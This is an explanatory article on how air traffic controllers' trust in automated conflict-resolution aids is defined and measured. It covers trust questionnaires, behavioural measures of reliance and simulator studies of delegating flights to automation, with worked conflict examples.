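# Air Traffic Controllers' Trust in Automated Conflict-Resolution Aids, and How It Shapes Delegation and Reliance

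## Aircraft conflicts, the aids that help resolve them, and what trust means

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by instructing pilots to turn, climb, descend or change speed. Engineers have tried for more than fifty years to automate part of that work with conflict-resolution aids, software that helps a controller choose an instruction, proposes one, or issues it. Controllers often ignore these aids, and the usual explanation is a lack of trust. Whether that explanation is right depends partly on what the aid does and partly on what "trust" means, and researchers have defined trust in several incompatible ways.

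### The controller's task

An en-route controller looks after aircraft between their departure and arrival areas, mostly as they climb to cruising height, cruise, or descend. Each controller works one block of airspace, called a sector, using a radar display and a radio. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how NATS, the company that runs en-route control in the United Kingdom, trains beginners for the job. The basic course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises. Instructors grade students on safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and "human factors" such as resilience after mistakes. Much of this goes beyond keeping aircraft apart. For example, an aircraft has to leave the sector at the point and height the controller agreed with the next sector,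 and a safe manoeuvre that breaks the agreement makes work for someone else.

The separation minima on that course are 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, which are typical for en-route airspace. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and "miles" in air traffic control normally means nautical miles.) Either distance is enough by itself, so one aircraft may pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation, and most of a controller's skill goes into preventing that loss. NATS teaches students to control traffic so that aircraft would stay separated even if the controller gave no further instructions.

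Detecting a conflict means projecting two flight paths forward and finding that they come too close. Resolving it means choosing an instruction that keeps the aircraft apart, creates no new conflict with a third aircraft, and still gets each one to the right exit. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) listed two tasks involved in detection among human controllers' weaknesses, namely projecting complex flight paths through space and time and monitoring for rare, unexpected events. It listed problem solving, which resolution requires, as a strength. It said controllers solve problems very effectively when they have accurate information that stays in view, and can clearly outdo automation when a problem calls for creativity. That comparison with automation is nearly thirty years old and is weak evidence about present-day computers, but it may help explain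 why detection software spread long before resolution software did.

### A worked conflict

Aircraft A flies east at 480 knots and is 40 miles west of a point where its track crosses that of aircraft B. B flies north at 480 knots, 44 miles south of the same point, at the same level. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 8 miles a minute, so after t minutes A has 40 − 8t miles left to the crossing point and B has 44 − 8t. The tracks meet at a right angle, and Pythagoras gives the distance between the aircraft:

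distance² = (40 − 8t)² + (44 − 8t)²

The sum is smallest when 8t = 42, which is after 5¼ minutes. A is then 2 miles past the crossing point and B is 2 miles short of it, so they are √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 miles, apart. The distance is below 5 miles for about 44 seconds, starting after 4 minutes and 53 seconds. The controller therefore has a little under five minutes to resolve this conflict.

Turning B 10 degrees left would resolve the conflict, because B would pass behind A and the closest approach would grow to 8.0 miles. The same turn to the right would leave only 2.4 miles. These figures ignore wind and the time that pilots and aircraft take to respond. After the left turn, the controller must turn B back towards its route.

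A speed change also works if the controller slows B, because A reaches the crossing point first and delaying B widens the gap. Slowing B by 20 knots gives a separation of 4.1 miles, which is not enough, but slowing it by 40 knots gives 5.4 miles. Slowing A by 40 knots instead would bring the two aircraft within about a quarter of a mile of each other.

The third method is to change level. If B climbs or descends 1,000 feet within the 4 minutes and 53 seconds, both aircraft can keep their headings and speeds, as long as the new level is free of other traffic. Competent controllers could reasonably disagree about which of these instructions to give, and a controller could reasonably disagree with a computer.

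### Three kinds of aid

The National Research Council ranks decision automation on a ten-level scale, and conflict-resolution aids span most of it. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, which is roughly what a display of options does. For aircraft B, the display would mark the headings that keep clear of aircraft A and leave the controller to pick one.

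Levels 3 to 5 correspond to advisories. At level 3 the software narrows the choice to a few options, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. B's controller would see a specific proposal, such as a left turn of 10 degrees, and would accept or reject it.

From level 6 upwards, the automation acts without needing the human's approval. At level 6 the human first has a limited time to veto the action, at level 7 the automation acts and then informs the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human. Aircraft B would receive a new heading that the controller had neither chosen nor approved.

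Choosing an instruction and sending it are separate steps, so a system can automate the message without automating the decision. At the lower levels of automation, the controller can speak the chosen instruction over the radio or send it to the cockpit by data link with a single keystroke. The National Research Council recommended that tasks as uncertain as instructing aircraft stay at these levels. A pilot may be unable to follow an instruction or may follow it incorrectly, whereas transferring a flight to another controller has predictable consequences. The recommendation was a judgement about risk rather than an experimental result, but it is close to what live systems still do.

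### The solution space diagram

One display of options, the solution space diagram, comes from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Borst, Westin and Hilburn, in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation* (2012), explain its geometry, which robotics researchers know as the velocity obstacle. Applied to the worked conflict, with B as the aircraft to be moved, it goes like this:

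1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around A. B must stay out of it.
2. Take B's velocity relative to A, that is, B's movement as someone on board A would see it. Draw the two lines from B that just touch the circle. If the relative velocity points between those lines, B will enter the circle. A and B start 59.5 miles apart, so the wedge between the lines is about 10 degrees wide.
3. Add A's own velocity to every point of the wedge. A controller cannot tell a pilot to fly a relative velocity, and this shift converts the wedge into ordinary headings and speeds.
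4. Draw B's lowest and highest possible speeds as two rings around it. Everything between the rings is a velocity that B can fly. The part inside the wedge leads to a loss of separation, and the part outside is the solution space.
5. Do the same for each of the other aircraft nearby. Every wedge takes away some of the free area.

For their simulator, Borst and colleagues simplified the picture to a band of headings around the aircraft at its current speed. Red marks headings that would lead to a loss of separation within 5 minutes, and yellow marks those that would do so in 5 to 20 minutes. If the displayed speeds are ground speeds, B's band would be red from about 356 degrees to about 004 and yellow from there to about 015. The controller clicks on the aircraft, drags its velocity line to a clear part of the band and presses Enter. The mouse wheel changes the speed in steps of 10 knots and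 redraws the band. B's present heading would be clear at 440 knots, four steps slower.

The diagram shows which options are safe but does not rank them. In 2012 it covered only the horizontal plane, which limited its usefulness because controllers often prefer to resolve a conflict by changing an aircraft's level. It could not help a controller whose first thought was to climb B to avoid A.

### What controllers have in late 2026

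Detection tools are common. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, lists 24 countries that use the same set of controller tools. Among other things, these tools project selected flights forward so controllers can spot conflicts well in advance.

At least one control centre uses a tool that shows controllers their options as well as possible conflicts. Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht, which supervises up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced the tool, named LORD, in March 2024. According to TU Delft (2024), whose research on displays of this type lies behind it, LORD shows the complete space of safe and unsafe actions, whereas the centre's earlier software only flagged conflicts. TU Delft was announcing its own success and gave no figures on how often controllers use LORD or what difference it makes. Carvell and colleagues, several of whom work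 at NATS, were slightly too sweeping when they wrote in January 2026 that operational tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". Their description does hold for advisories and for automation that acts, because LORD leaves the choice to the controller and ARGOS, Eurocontrol's more ambitious prototype, was not yet in operation when they wrote.

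The most prominent launch since then came on 21 September 2026, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of an AI-supported system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington, D.C., as the first part of a planned national rollout. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART draws on roughly 200 sources of data, on subjects ranging from the weather to staffing levels, and that FAA staff must review its recommendations.

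SMART is a planning tool rather than a conflict-resolution aid, although the FAA advertises that it will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". Those conflicts are mostly clashes between plans, such as more flights than the available capacity can take. In the contract announcement, FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), FAA administrator Bryan Bedford spoke of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays, and the stated purpose is to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The fact sheet, FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, places the software in a "planning layer" and leaves controllers responsible for separation. Ryan gives its horizon as hours or days, whereas the controller of A and B had five minutes.

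People with different interests in the project agree on this. E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* reports that two of the three companies involved said SMART would not replace controllers in their second-by-second decisions. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes a blunter statement from Nick Daniels, the president of the controllers' union: "Humans will separate airplanes." If SMART reduces congestion, controllers may face fewer conflicts, but it does not resolve the conflicts that remain.

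Automated resolution exists in the cockpit as a last resort. Onboard collision-avoidance equipment gives pilots a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously near. Early experience was mixed. The National Research Council noted in 1998 that pilots following these advisories changed altitude by nearly twice the recommended amount, 600 feet instead of 300, and did not always tell the controller. The advisories go to pilots, and controllers have no say in accepting them.

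Controllers have therefore had almost no chance to accept or reject a computer's specific solution in live en-route traffic, so evidence about how they treat advisories has to come mainly from simulators, where a wrong decision endangers nobody.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the literature on trust in automation depends on distinguishing what a controller thinks of an aid from what the controller does with it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, so a controller who accepts an advisory to turn aircraft B relies on the aid, whatever they think of it.

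Lee and See base the link between trust and reliance on a framework by the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A controller who has watched an aid handle crossing traffic well might believe it is good at this (belief), expect it to do well again (trust), plan to use it at the next crossing (intention) and then accept its advisory (reliance), though any of these steps can fail to lead to the next.

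Trust has other definitions. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, which Lee and See acknowledge as the most widely accepted, treats trust as an intention: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Other researchers equate trust with the resulting behaviour. Lee and See object that this mixes the effect of trust with the effects of workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation, which also influence what people do. The objection matters for air traffic control because, if trusting an aid simply means using it, then "controllers do not use the aid because they do not trust it" is true by definition and does not explain why they don't use it.

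On the narrower definition, the statement can be false. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. In the conflict between A and B, an experienced controller may have turned B before the advisory appears, or may find that checking the advisory takes longer than giving the instruction. A controller who thinks well of the aid may also not use it because they trust their own judgement more. Conversely, a controller with serious doubts about the aid might accept an advisory in heavy traffic because there is no time to work out an alternative. An observer who counted only accepted advisories would misjudge how much each of these controllers trusts the aid.

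Delegation is a stronger form of reliance. The controller hands a task, a conflict or a whole flight to the automation, which then acts on it. With an advisory, the controller can still inspect each solution before it reaches a pilot. After delegating, the controller either loses that check or can only monitor the automation and perhaps veto its actions, so someone who accepts nearly every advisory might still refuse to delegate. Lee and See caution that treating reliance as on or off simplifies what is usually a matter of degree.

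The standard terms for faulty reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is over-reliance, in which people depend on automation that is wrong or unfit for the job and may stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they name false alarms as a common cause. They also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for its effect on human performance, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Lee and See give examples from outside air traffic control. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

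Calibration is the match between a person's trust in an aid and how well the aid performs. Trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is what Lee and See call distrust. Low trust in a poor aid is therefore good calibration. Trust can also differ between an aid's functions. A controller might reasonably trust an aid to detect the conflict between A and B but have very little trust in its proposed solution, and a single question about trust in "the system" would not distinguish the two.

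The same reasoning applies to under-use. A controller does not under-use the aid by rejecting an advisory that would have turned B towards a third aircraft, or by rejecting a sound advisory in favour of an equally good solution. To show under-use, a researcher has to compare what happened with what the aid's solution would have achieved, because a low acceptance rate can include rejections like these.

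## Measuring controllers' trust with questionnaires

Researchers usually assess controllers' trust in an aid by asking them about it. A questionnaire takes a few minutes, suits any kind of aid, and has questions that are about trust itself rather than its effects on behaviour. The answers help to explain under-use only if they reflect trust rather than something similar, such as liking, and if controllers who report more trust also rely on the aid more, but there is little evidence on either point.

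### Eurocontrol's trust index

In 2000 Eurocontrol started a project called SHAPE to study how new automation would affect controllers, and gave the work on trust to a British defence research agency that later became QinetiQ. Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) describe the resulting questionnaire, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*. They define trust as the extent to which a user is willing to act on a tool's information, recommendations, actions and decisions. Under this definition trust is an intention, as it is for Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whereas Lee and See define it as an attitude.

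To choose the items, the team started from ten dimensions of trust in computers that Madsen and Gregor identified in 2000 and kept the seven they considered least ambiguous for air traffic control. They relied on their own judgement and did not analyse controllers' answers to see which items belonged together.

Controllers fill in SATI before and after a day of simulator runs. Before the first run, they mark their overall trust in the system on a line from 0 to 100% and write whether they would use the tools with live traffic. After the last run, they rate a tool on the seven factors, each from −5 to +5, and rank the factors by importance from 1 (least) to 7 (most). They also mark, from 0 to 100%, their trust in the tool, their colleagues, the simulated system, others such as pilots, and themselves. Finally, they mark their overall trust again and explain any change.

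Here is an invented answer sheet from a controller who has spent a day with an aid that proposes turns:

| Factor | What the controller rates | Rating | Importance | Rating × importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of the time the tool is working | +4 | 3 | +12 |
| Accuracy | Correctness of the displayed data | +3 | 4 | +12 |
| Understanding | Own grasp of the tool's behaviour and displayed intent | −2 | 6 | −12 |
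| Faith | Belief in the tool in unknown situations | −4 | 7 | −28 |
| Liking | Enjoyment of using the tool | +3 | 1 | +3 |
| Familiarity | How easy, natural and friendly the tool is | +4 | 2 | +8 |
| Robustness | Recovery from errors | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| Total | | +7 | 28 | −10 |

Goillau and colleagues give no formula for combining the ratings on such a sheet into one number. A plain average is +1.0, which looks like mild trust, but weighting each rating by its importance gives −10/28, or about −0.4, which looks like mild distrust. The individual ratings are more useful than either figure because they show that this controller cannot follow what the aid is doing and does not believe in it outside familiar situations.

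The positive average comes entirely from the items on liking and familiarity, which together contribute +7, while the other five ratings add up to zero. These items reflect how pleasant the aid is to use, so a designer could raise the score by tidying the display without changing the advisories.

A low score is ambiguous too. The psychologist Neville Moray, who reviewed the work, pointed out that a low score could mean that the tool does not deserve trust or that the controllers need more training with it.

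### What the controllers made of it

Goillau and colleagues tested early versions of the questionnaire in two simulations at Eurocontrol's experimental centre in Brétigny, France. Two Irish and two Romanian controllers completed one version in November 2000, and twenty Scandinavian and German controllers completed a revised version in December. Both simulations included medium-term conflict detection, a tool that warns of conflicts well in advance, so the trials give little evidence about trust in advisories.

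Nobody compared the trust scores with what the controllers did, because the November group was too small and technical problems had disrupted the December simulation. Those problems lowered average trust, which Goillau and colleagues take as a sign that SATI responds to reliability. It may, but the controllers may have been rating the faulty simulator rather than the conflict-detection tool running on it.

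The controllers were able to fill in the form but objected to the idea that trust can be measured in degrees. They saw trust as a matter of yes or no, so a "57% trust level" meant nothing to them, but they thought confidence could vary. In a supplementary questionnaire, 78% agreed that they either trusted or did not trust air traffic control automation, and 78% agreed that they had varying degrees of confidence in it. They said they would use a tool they trusted as long as their confidence in it for the situation at hand was above a certain minimum.

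Moray suggested reconciling this with graded scales by supposing that the underlying quantity may vary continuously while the resulting decision flips at some threshold. Suppose a controller will use an aid only at 95% confidence. If a better display raises confidence from 60% to 90%, the rating rises 30 points, but the controller still won't use the aid until confidence rises another five points. Another controller with a threshold of 80% would already be using it at 90%. A researcher who looked for a steady rise in use with each extra point of trust could find very little in such a group, even though confidence determined every decision.

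In the December simulation, some controllers did not use the conflict-detection tool because they doubted its reliability, and others because they found that it did not help them. A record of who switched the tool on would not have distinguished the two groups. SATI would not have separated them cleanly either, because it had no item on usefulness.

The team later consulted two experienced former controllers from the UK, who asked for that item, "Does it make your task easier?" They also wanted to drop faith, since controllers could not know how a tool would perform in situations nobody had seen, and to merge reliability with robustness. They doubted that many controllers would answer honestly about trust in their colleagues.

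Goillau and colleagues put much of this into a new version, which they had not tested when they published it. Controllers answer a yes-or-no question about trust and rate their confidence on percentage scales. They fill in a separate sheet for each tool, because the researchers had warned that controllers would otherwise rate a whole system at the level of its least trusted part. The factors are now usefulness, reliability, accuracy, understanding, liking and ease of use. If the invented controller gave the aid +3 for usefulness and kept the other ratings, the plain average would rise from +1.0 to +2.5, mainly because the form no longer includes the item that scored −4.

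Eurocontrol revised its questionnaires, including SATI, again in 2007. According to Eurocontrol's *SHAPE* summary, the aims were to make them easier to use, improve their psychometric properties (roughly, how consistently and accurately they measure) and give better guidance on analysing the data, which the 2003 version certainly needed. As the invented sheet shows, a SATI score means little unless the researcher also reports which version they used and how they calculated the score.

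### A general scale and NASA's adaptation

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) contains twelve statements that could apply to any automated system. People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, its action will have a harmful outcome, the person is suspicious of it, and the person is wary of it. In the other seven, the person is confident in the system, can trust it and is familiar with it, and the system provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable.

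Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) note in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* that researchers can combine the items into one score or score trust and distrust separately. The argument for a single score is based on evidence from Jian and colleagues that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one continuum.

Suppose the controller from the SATI example also fills in this scale. On the distrust items, they give 1 for deceptive, 1 for underhanded, 5 for suspicious, 6 for wary and 3 for harmful, an average of 3.2. On the trust items, they give 6 for both reliable and familiar, 5 for dependable and 4 for each of the other four, an average of 4.7. To get a single score, the analyst reverses the distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so a 6 for wary becomes a 2. The twelve numbers add to 57 and average 4.75.

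The average of 4.75 is above the midpoint of 4, even though this controller is very wary of the aid. Fourteen of the 57 points come from denying that the aid is deceptive or underhanded, and few controllers would describe software that calculates headings in those terms. Without those two items, the average drops to 4.3. The familiarity item is also an odd measure of trust, since a controller might know a tool well from having watched it fail.

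Goillau and colleagues preferred Madsen and Gregor's approach partly because they found the Jian scale emotional and thought it could influence people negatively. NASA researchers adapted the scale instead. *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale to an Air Traffic Management Environment* (Mercer, Hunt and Martin, 2014) describes two 2013 simulations that used seven of the twelve items in January and eight in September. The researchers worried that the original would not fit the technology or the people, so they reworded items for air traffic management while keeping the key words or synonyms of them. They kept the seven-point scale but labelled the middle "moderately" and changed the top label from "extremely" to "very". Controllers may be more willing to call an aid very reliable than extremely reliable, so scores on the two versions may not be directly comparable.

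Mercer and colleagues wanted to measure a controller's underlying attitude, without scores changing in response to temporary inaccuracies such as those caused by a wrong weather forecast. This approach is reasonable for comparing attitudes towards different tools, but it suits research on calibration less well, because well-calibrated trust should fall when an aid becomes less accurate.

The participants in Mercer and colleagues' study were all retired controllers over forty. Only four took part in January, working two simulated en-route sectors. The study reports high inter-item reliability, meaning that people who gave a high answer to one item tended to give high answers to the rest. That would also happen if every item measured a general liking for the tool rather than trust. High reliability also does not establish that people with higher scores use the automation more.

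### People, timing and simulators

Trust scores vary with the person as well as the aid. Miramontes, Tesoro and colleagues (2015) found in *Training Student Air Traffic Controllers to Trust Automation* that students with higher emotional stability reported more trust in automation. If two groups each use a different aid, a chance difference in personality between the groups could be mistaken for a difference between the aids. Testing the same people with both aids avoids this, although experience with one may then affect their view of the other.

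The timing of the questions matters too. SATI's morning question largely measures what controllers expect, while their evening answers may mostly reflect a single event. Controllers in the Brétigny trials said they could forgive a tool for missing a complicated conflict but would lose trust if it missed one simple head-on conflict. The same group also commented that confidence returns to its earlier level immediately after a failure. If so, a form filled in at the end of the day would miss the dip. Asking more often would help to show whether confidence recovers that quickly, but every extra question takes controllers' attention away from the traffic.

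Measuring trust in a simulator adds uncertainty. Goillau and colleagues suspected that controllers might make allowances for a tool in a simulation but refuse to rely on it when lives and reputations were at stake. Moray disagreed, because he had found no difference in how British military controllers worked in a simulator and with real aircraft. Even if he is right about behaviour, a few days' practice with a new tool cannot produce the kind of trust that controllers build over months of live use.

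Translation is a problem in Europe, where many controllers answer in a second language. The French word *confiance* means both trust and confidence, which the controllers at Brétigny insisted were different.

Trust in a tool may not be separable from trust in the people around it. A controller might accept an unfamiliar aid because they trust the organisation that approved it. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) covers controllers' trust in their tools alongside their trust in one another and in the institution that trains them and holds them accountable. SATI's separate ratings for tool, colleagues and self partly distinguish these kinds of trust, but they leave out the employer.

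### Judged competence and trust

For doctoral research completed at Trinity College Dublin in 2005, 70 working controllers (26 Irish and 44 Italian) read ten short stories about a controller at work. After each story, they decided whether they would trust the controller and the technology in it, and rated how competent and how trustworthy each was. The research was based on the idea that trust depends mainly on perceived competence.

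French, Irish and Italian controllers first listed the qualities of a competent colleague and of competent technology, then ranked them by choosing between pairs. The rankings differed by country. For technology, for example, French controllers put speed at the top, while Irish and Italian controllers put it at the bottom. Of the 70 controllers who read the stories, 43 received versions that described the character or the tool with qualities from the top or bottom of their own country's rankings. The other 27 read the stories without these descriptions.

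Ratings of competence and trustworthiness rose and fell together in both countries, for people and for technology. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each controller gave both ratings on the same form, about the same story, and a good general impression would probably have raised both. The added descriptions were a better test, and they did not significantly affect whom or what the controllers chose to trust.

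That failure does not refute the idea, because the descriptions hardly changed the competence ratings either. The two groups differed significantly only in the Italians' ratings of the controller in one story, and with so many comparisons, chance could easily produce one such difference. The descriptions probably had little effect because they were all favourable. Controllers found it unacceptable to talk about an incompetent colleague, so the descriptions contrasted a competent controller with a slightly more competent one. The research therefore shows that controllers associate competence with trustworthiness, but not whether they would trust a more competent aid more.

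The controllers were also asked whether they would generally trust a technology until they had clear evidence against it, or not trust it until they had clear evidence in its favour. Those who chose the more trusting statement also tended to trust the technology in the stories, with a modest correlation of about 0.35 with both countries combined, but this link was absent among the Irish controllers. The controllers did not have to rely on any of the tools they said they would trust in the stories.

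### Measuring reliance from behaviour

In a simulator, researchers can record what controllers do with an aid without asking them anything. The usual measures are the share of advisories a controller accepts, the response time for each advisory, and the share of flights the controller delegates. Researchers can also count how often a controller overrides the automation.

These figures measure reliance rather than trust, and each can be misread. A controller who accepts an advisory within two seconds may trust the aid or may already have decided on the same turn. A slow response may reflect doubt or an interruption by a pilot's radio call. Two controllers might each delegate 12 of 20 flights, one choosing flights with no traffic nearby and the other choosing flights in conflict. Eye tracking can help show whether a controller checked an advisory before accepting it. The U.S. Army Aeromedical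 Research Laboratory combined gaze measures with a trust questionnaire and records of reliance in an experiment with 24 aviators.

The acceptance rate can hide what matters most, which is whether a controller accepts good advisories and rejects bad ones. It is still the most tempting of these measures because it is a single number and easy to collect. Suppose an aid issues 100 advisories, of which 80 are good (they would lead to a better result than the controller's own solution) and 20 are bad (they would lead to a worse one). A selective controller accepts 85% of the good advisories and 10% of the bad ones, while an indiscriminate controller accepts 70% of both. Both controllers have an acceptance rate of 70%.

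| | Selective controller | Indiscriminate controller |
|---|---|---|
| Good advisories accepted, of 80 | 68 | 56 |
| Bad advisories accepted, of 20 | 2 | 14 |
| All advisories accepted, of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Good advisories rejected (under-use) | 12 | 24 |
| Bad advisories accepted (over-reliance) | 2 | 14 |
| Total errors | 14 | 38 |

Both controllers accept 70 advisories, but the selective controller makes 14 errors and the indiscriminate controller makes 38, the number expected from accepting 70% of advisories at random. The indiscriminate controller both under-uses the aid, by rejecting correct advisories, and over-relies on it, by accepting incorrect ones. No single measure of how much they trust the aid could show both problems.

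A better measure is the acceptance rate for good advisories minus the rate for bad ones. This difference is 75 percentage points for the selective controller and zero for the indiscriminate one. Calculating it requires the same comparison of outcomes as any finding of under-use.

The overall acceptance rate also changes when the aid changes but the controller's standards stay the same. If 95% of the advisories were good, the selective controller would accept about 81% of all advisories instead of 70%. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project summary reports that controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own earlier solutions, so 100% acceptance is not a sensible target even for an aid that resolves conflicts as its user would.

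### Whether reported trust predicts use

Ranes and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with behaviour. Their participants were 17 US Army pilots, not air traffic controllers, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, and the experiment involved no conflicts between aircraft. In four trials of about five minutes each, they handled four tasks at once on a computer: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and dealing with communications. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and the software sometimes prompted them to do so when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

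Before the trials, the aviators completed a six-item questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation, and after each trial they completed the Jian scale. Those who were readier to trust automation reported more trust after the trials. Neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they handed over a task unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%.

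This is a reason not to rely on trust scores to predict use, but a sample of 17 is too small to rule out a connection. With one average trust score and one average level of use per pilot, an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.6, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one. The repeated trials add some precision, but the analysis could still have missed a moderate relationship. Samples of this size are common in the field. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, tested software that predicts conflicts with 16 certified controllers.

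The setting may have weakened the connection too. The aviators could switch the automation on and off with a mouse, and they lost only points when it made mistakes, so even someone with little trust in it had no strong reason not to try it. A controller who delegates a live flight is still responsible for the result, so doubts might have more influence on that decision. But a controller also has many more reasons unrelated to trust for not using an aid.

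The task and the workload did predict use. The aviators followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload. Without prompts, they handed resource management to the automation in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. The Jian scale could not have shown this difference between tasks because it gave one score per trial for the automation as a whole.

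## What controllers hand over to automation and what they keep

Controllers can delegate a single instruction, a conflict or a whole flight to automation, and their willingness to do so can vary from one flight to the next. In a simulator experiment at Maastricht, controllers left most level flights to the software but often stepped in when an aircraft had to change level or take a shortcut. The same controllers reported high trust in automation in general, so distrust alone does not explain their selectiveness.

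### One instruction, one conflict or one flight

A controller who accepts an advisory hands over very little and keeps control of both aircraft, but has to check the solution first. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) argue that checking a solution can take as long as thinking of one, and they compare the aid to a trainee who needs close supervision.

When a controller delegates a conflict, such as the earlier one between aircraft A and B, the automation chooses the instruction and sends it. The controller still handles everything else about A and B, monitors whether the solution works, and may have a short time to veto it. Once B's pilot has started to turn, the controller must give the pilot another instruction to take back control.

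When a controller delegates a flight, the automation issues all of that flight's instructions until it leaves the sector, including those unrelated to conflicts. In principle, the controller no longer needs to monitor the flight, so the human and the software can work on different aircraft without one checking the other. In the experiments below, controllers still had to do some monitoring, because they at least had to keep their own aircraft clear of the automated ones. Only some of the experiments let controllers take back a delegated flight.

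### Mixed conflicts

When the automation handles aircraft A and the controller handles aircraft B, a conflict between them is a mixed conflict. Two sensible solutions can then cancel each other out. For example, if the controller and the automation each climb their own aircraft by 1,000 feet, the two aircraft will still be at the same level, although either climb alone would have resolved the conflict.

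De Rooij's experiments avoided this problem by leaving every mixed conflict to the controller. That rule is clear, but it reduces the benefit of delegating A, because the controller still has to notice A, predict what the automation will do with it, and move B in time. If the automation doesn't show where it is about to start A's descent, the controller has to guess.

Researchers have proposed a different rule for systems in which each human controller is responsible for particular flights rather than a sector. An algorithm would assign the conflict to the controller whose aircraft can resolve it with the smaller change of plan. De Rooij and colleagues doubt this would suit a human working with a computer, because the controller may have a plan for the traffic that the software has no information about. Another approach, which de Rooij later tested, is to prevent mixed conflicts by assigning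 both aircraft to either the human or the automation.

### Six controllers who chose what to delegate

*Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) first reported an experiment with six qualified controllers from Maastricht, who averaged 15 years' experience. De Rooij's doctoral thesis, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), describes the experiment more fully. After ten minutes of training, each controller worked the same 95-minute simulation of 104 flights over the Netherlands and part of Germany, with about 21 in the airspace at a time.

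As each flight approached, its colour showed whether the suggestion was to keep it or delegate it. The controllers could ignore the suggestion, and could delegate a flight or take it back at any time. Each controller's suggestions followed a different rule. Two rules divided the flights by how much they had to climb or descend, two divided them by sector, one was to keep every flight, and one was to delegate every flight.

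The software kept delegated flights apart from one another by changing their levels, and brought each one to the level at which it had to leave the sector. It could not turn an aircraft or give it a "direct", an instruction to fly straight to a later point on its route.

Most controllers ignored the suggestions. The median share of flights delegated to the software over the run ranged from 58% to 94% across controllers, with an average of 81%. The controller whose display suggested keeping every flight delegated 91%, while the one whose display suggested delegating every flight delegated 75%. Measuring trust by agreement with the suggestions would wrongly classify the first controller as rejecting the automation, although that controller relied on it more than most.

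The controllers let the software handle nearly the whole crossing for 70% of the flights that entered and left the airspace at the same level, compared with 50% of those that had to change level. Afterwards, all six controllers agreed that flights with large level changes need a human, but they had left half of the flights with any level change almost entirely to the software.

Many interventions were very short. Over the six runs, controllers held 116 flights for a minute or less and never took 235 others. They had manual control for 23% of total flight time but gave 51% of the instructions. Typically, a controller took a flight, gave it a direct route, made sure it was clear of other traffic and delegated it to the automation.

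These interventions are weak evidence of distrust because the software could not give an aircraft a direct routing, so controllers had to step in to give one even if they trusted it. The controllers said they would have delegated more flights if the software could do this. Some other interventions suggest doubt about what the software would do. It did not show where it would start a descent, so controllers sometimes took an aircraft back to stop it from descending unexpectedly. One controller kept a slow, low-flying Beluga cargo aircraft for its whole crossing because it was close to the airspace below, where another centre's traffic might have got in its way.

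Workload seems to have mattered less. Only two of the six controllers listed it among their reasons for delegating or keeping a flight, whereas the traffic immediately around the flight was especially important. That may partly be because the simulation was fairly easy, since there was no radio to answer and the controllers rated their workload as low. Delegating a larger share of flights was not associated with lower workload ratings.

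The controllers rated their trust three times, each time by agreeing or disagreeing with one statement. Before the experiment, they reported high trust in automation in general. After the training, they reported very low trust in the unfamiliar program they were about to use. These two ratings were about different things, so the drop is less dramatic than it looks. After the run, their trust in the program had largely recovered, mainly, they said, because they had seen it perform well. This rise is better evidence of a change in trust because both ratings were about the same program.

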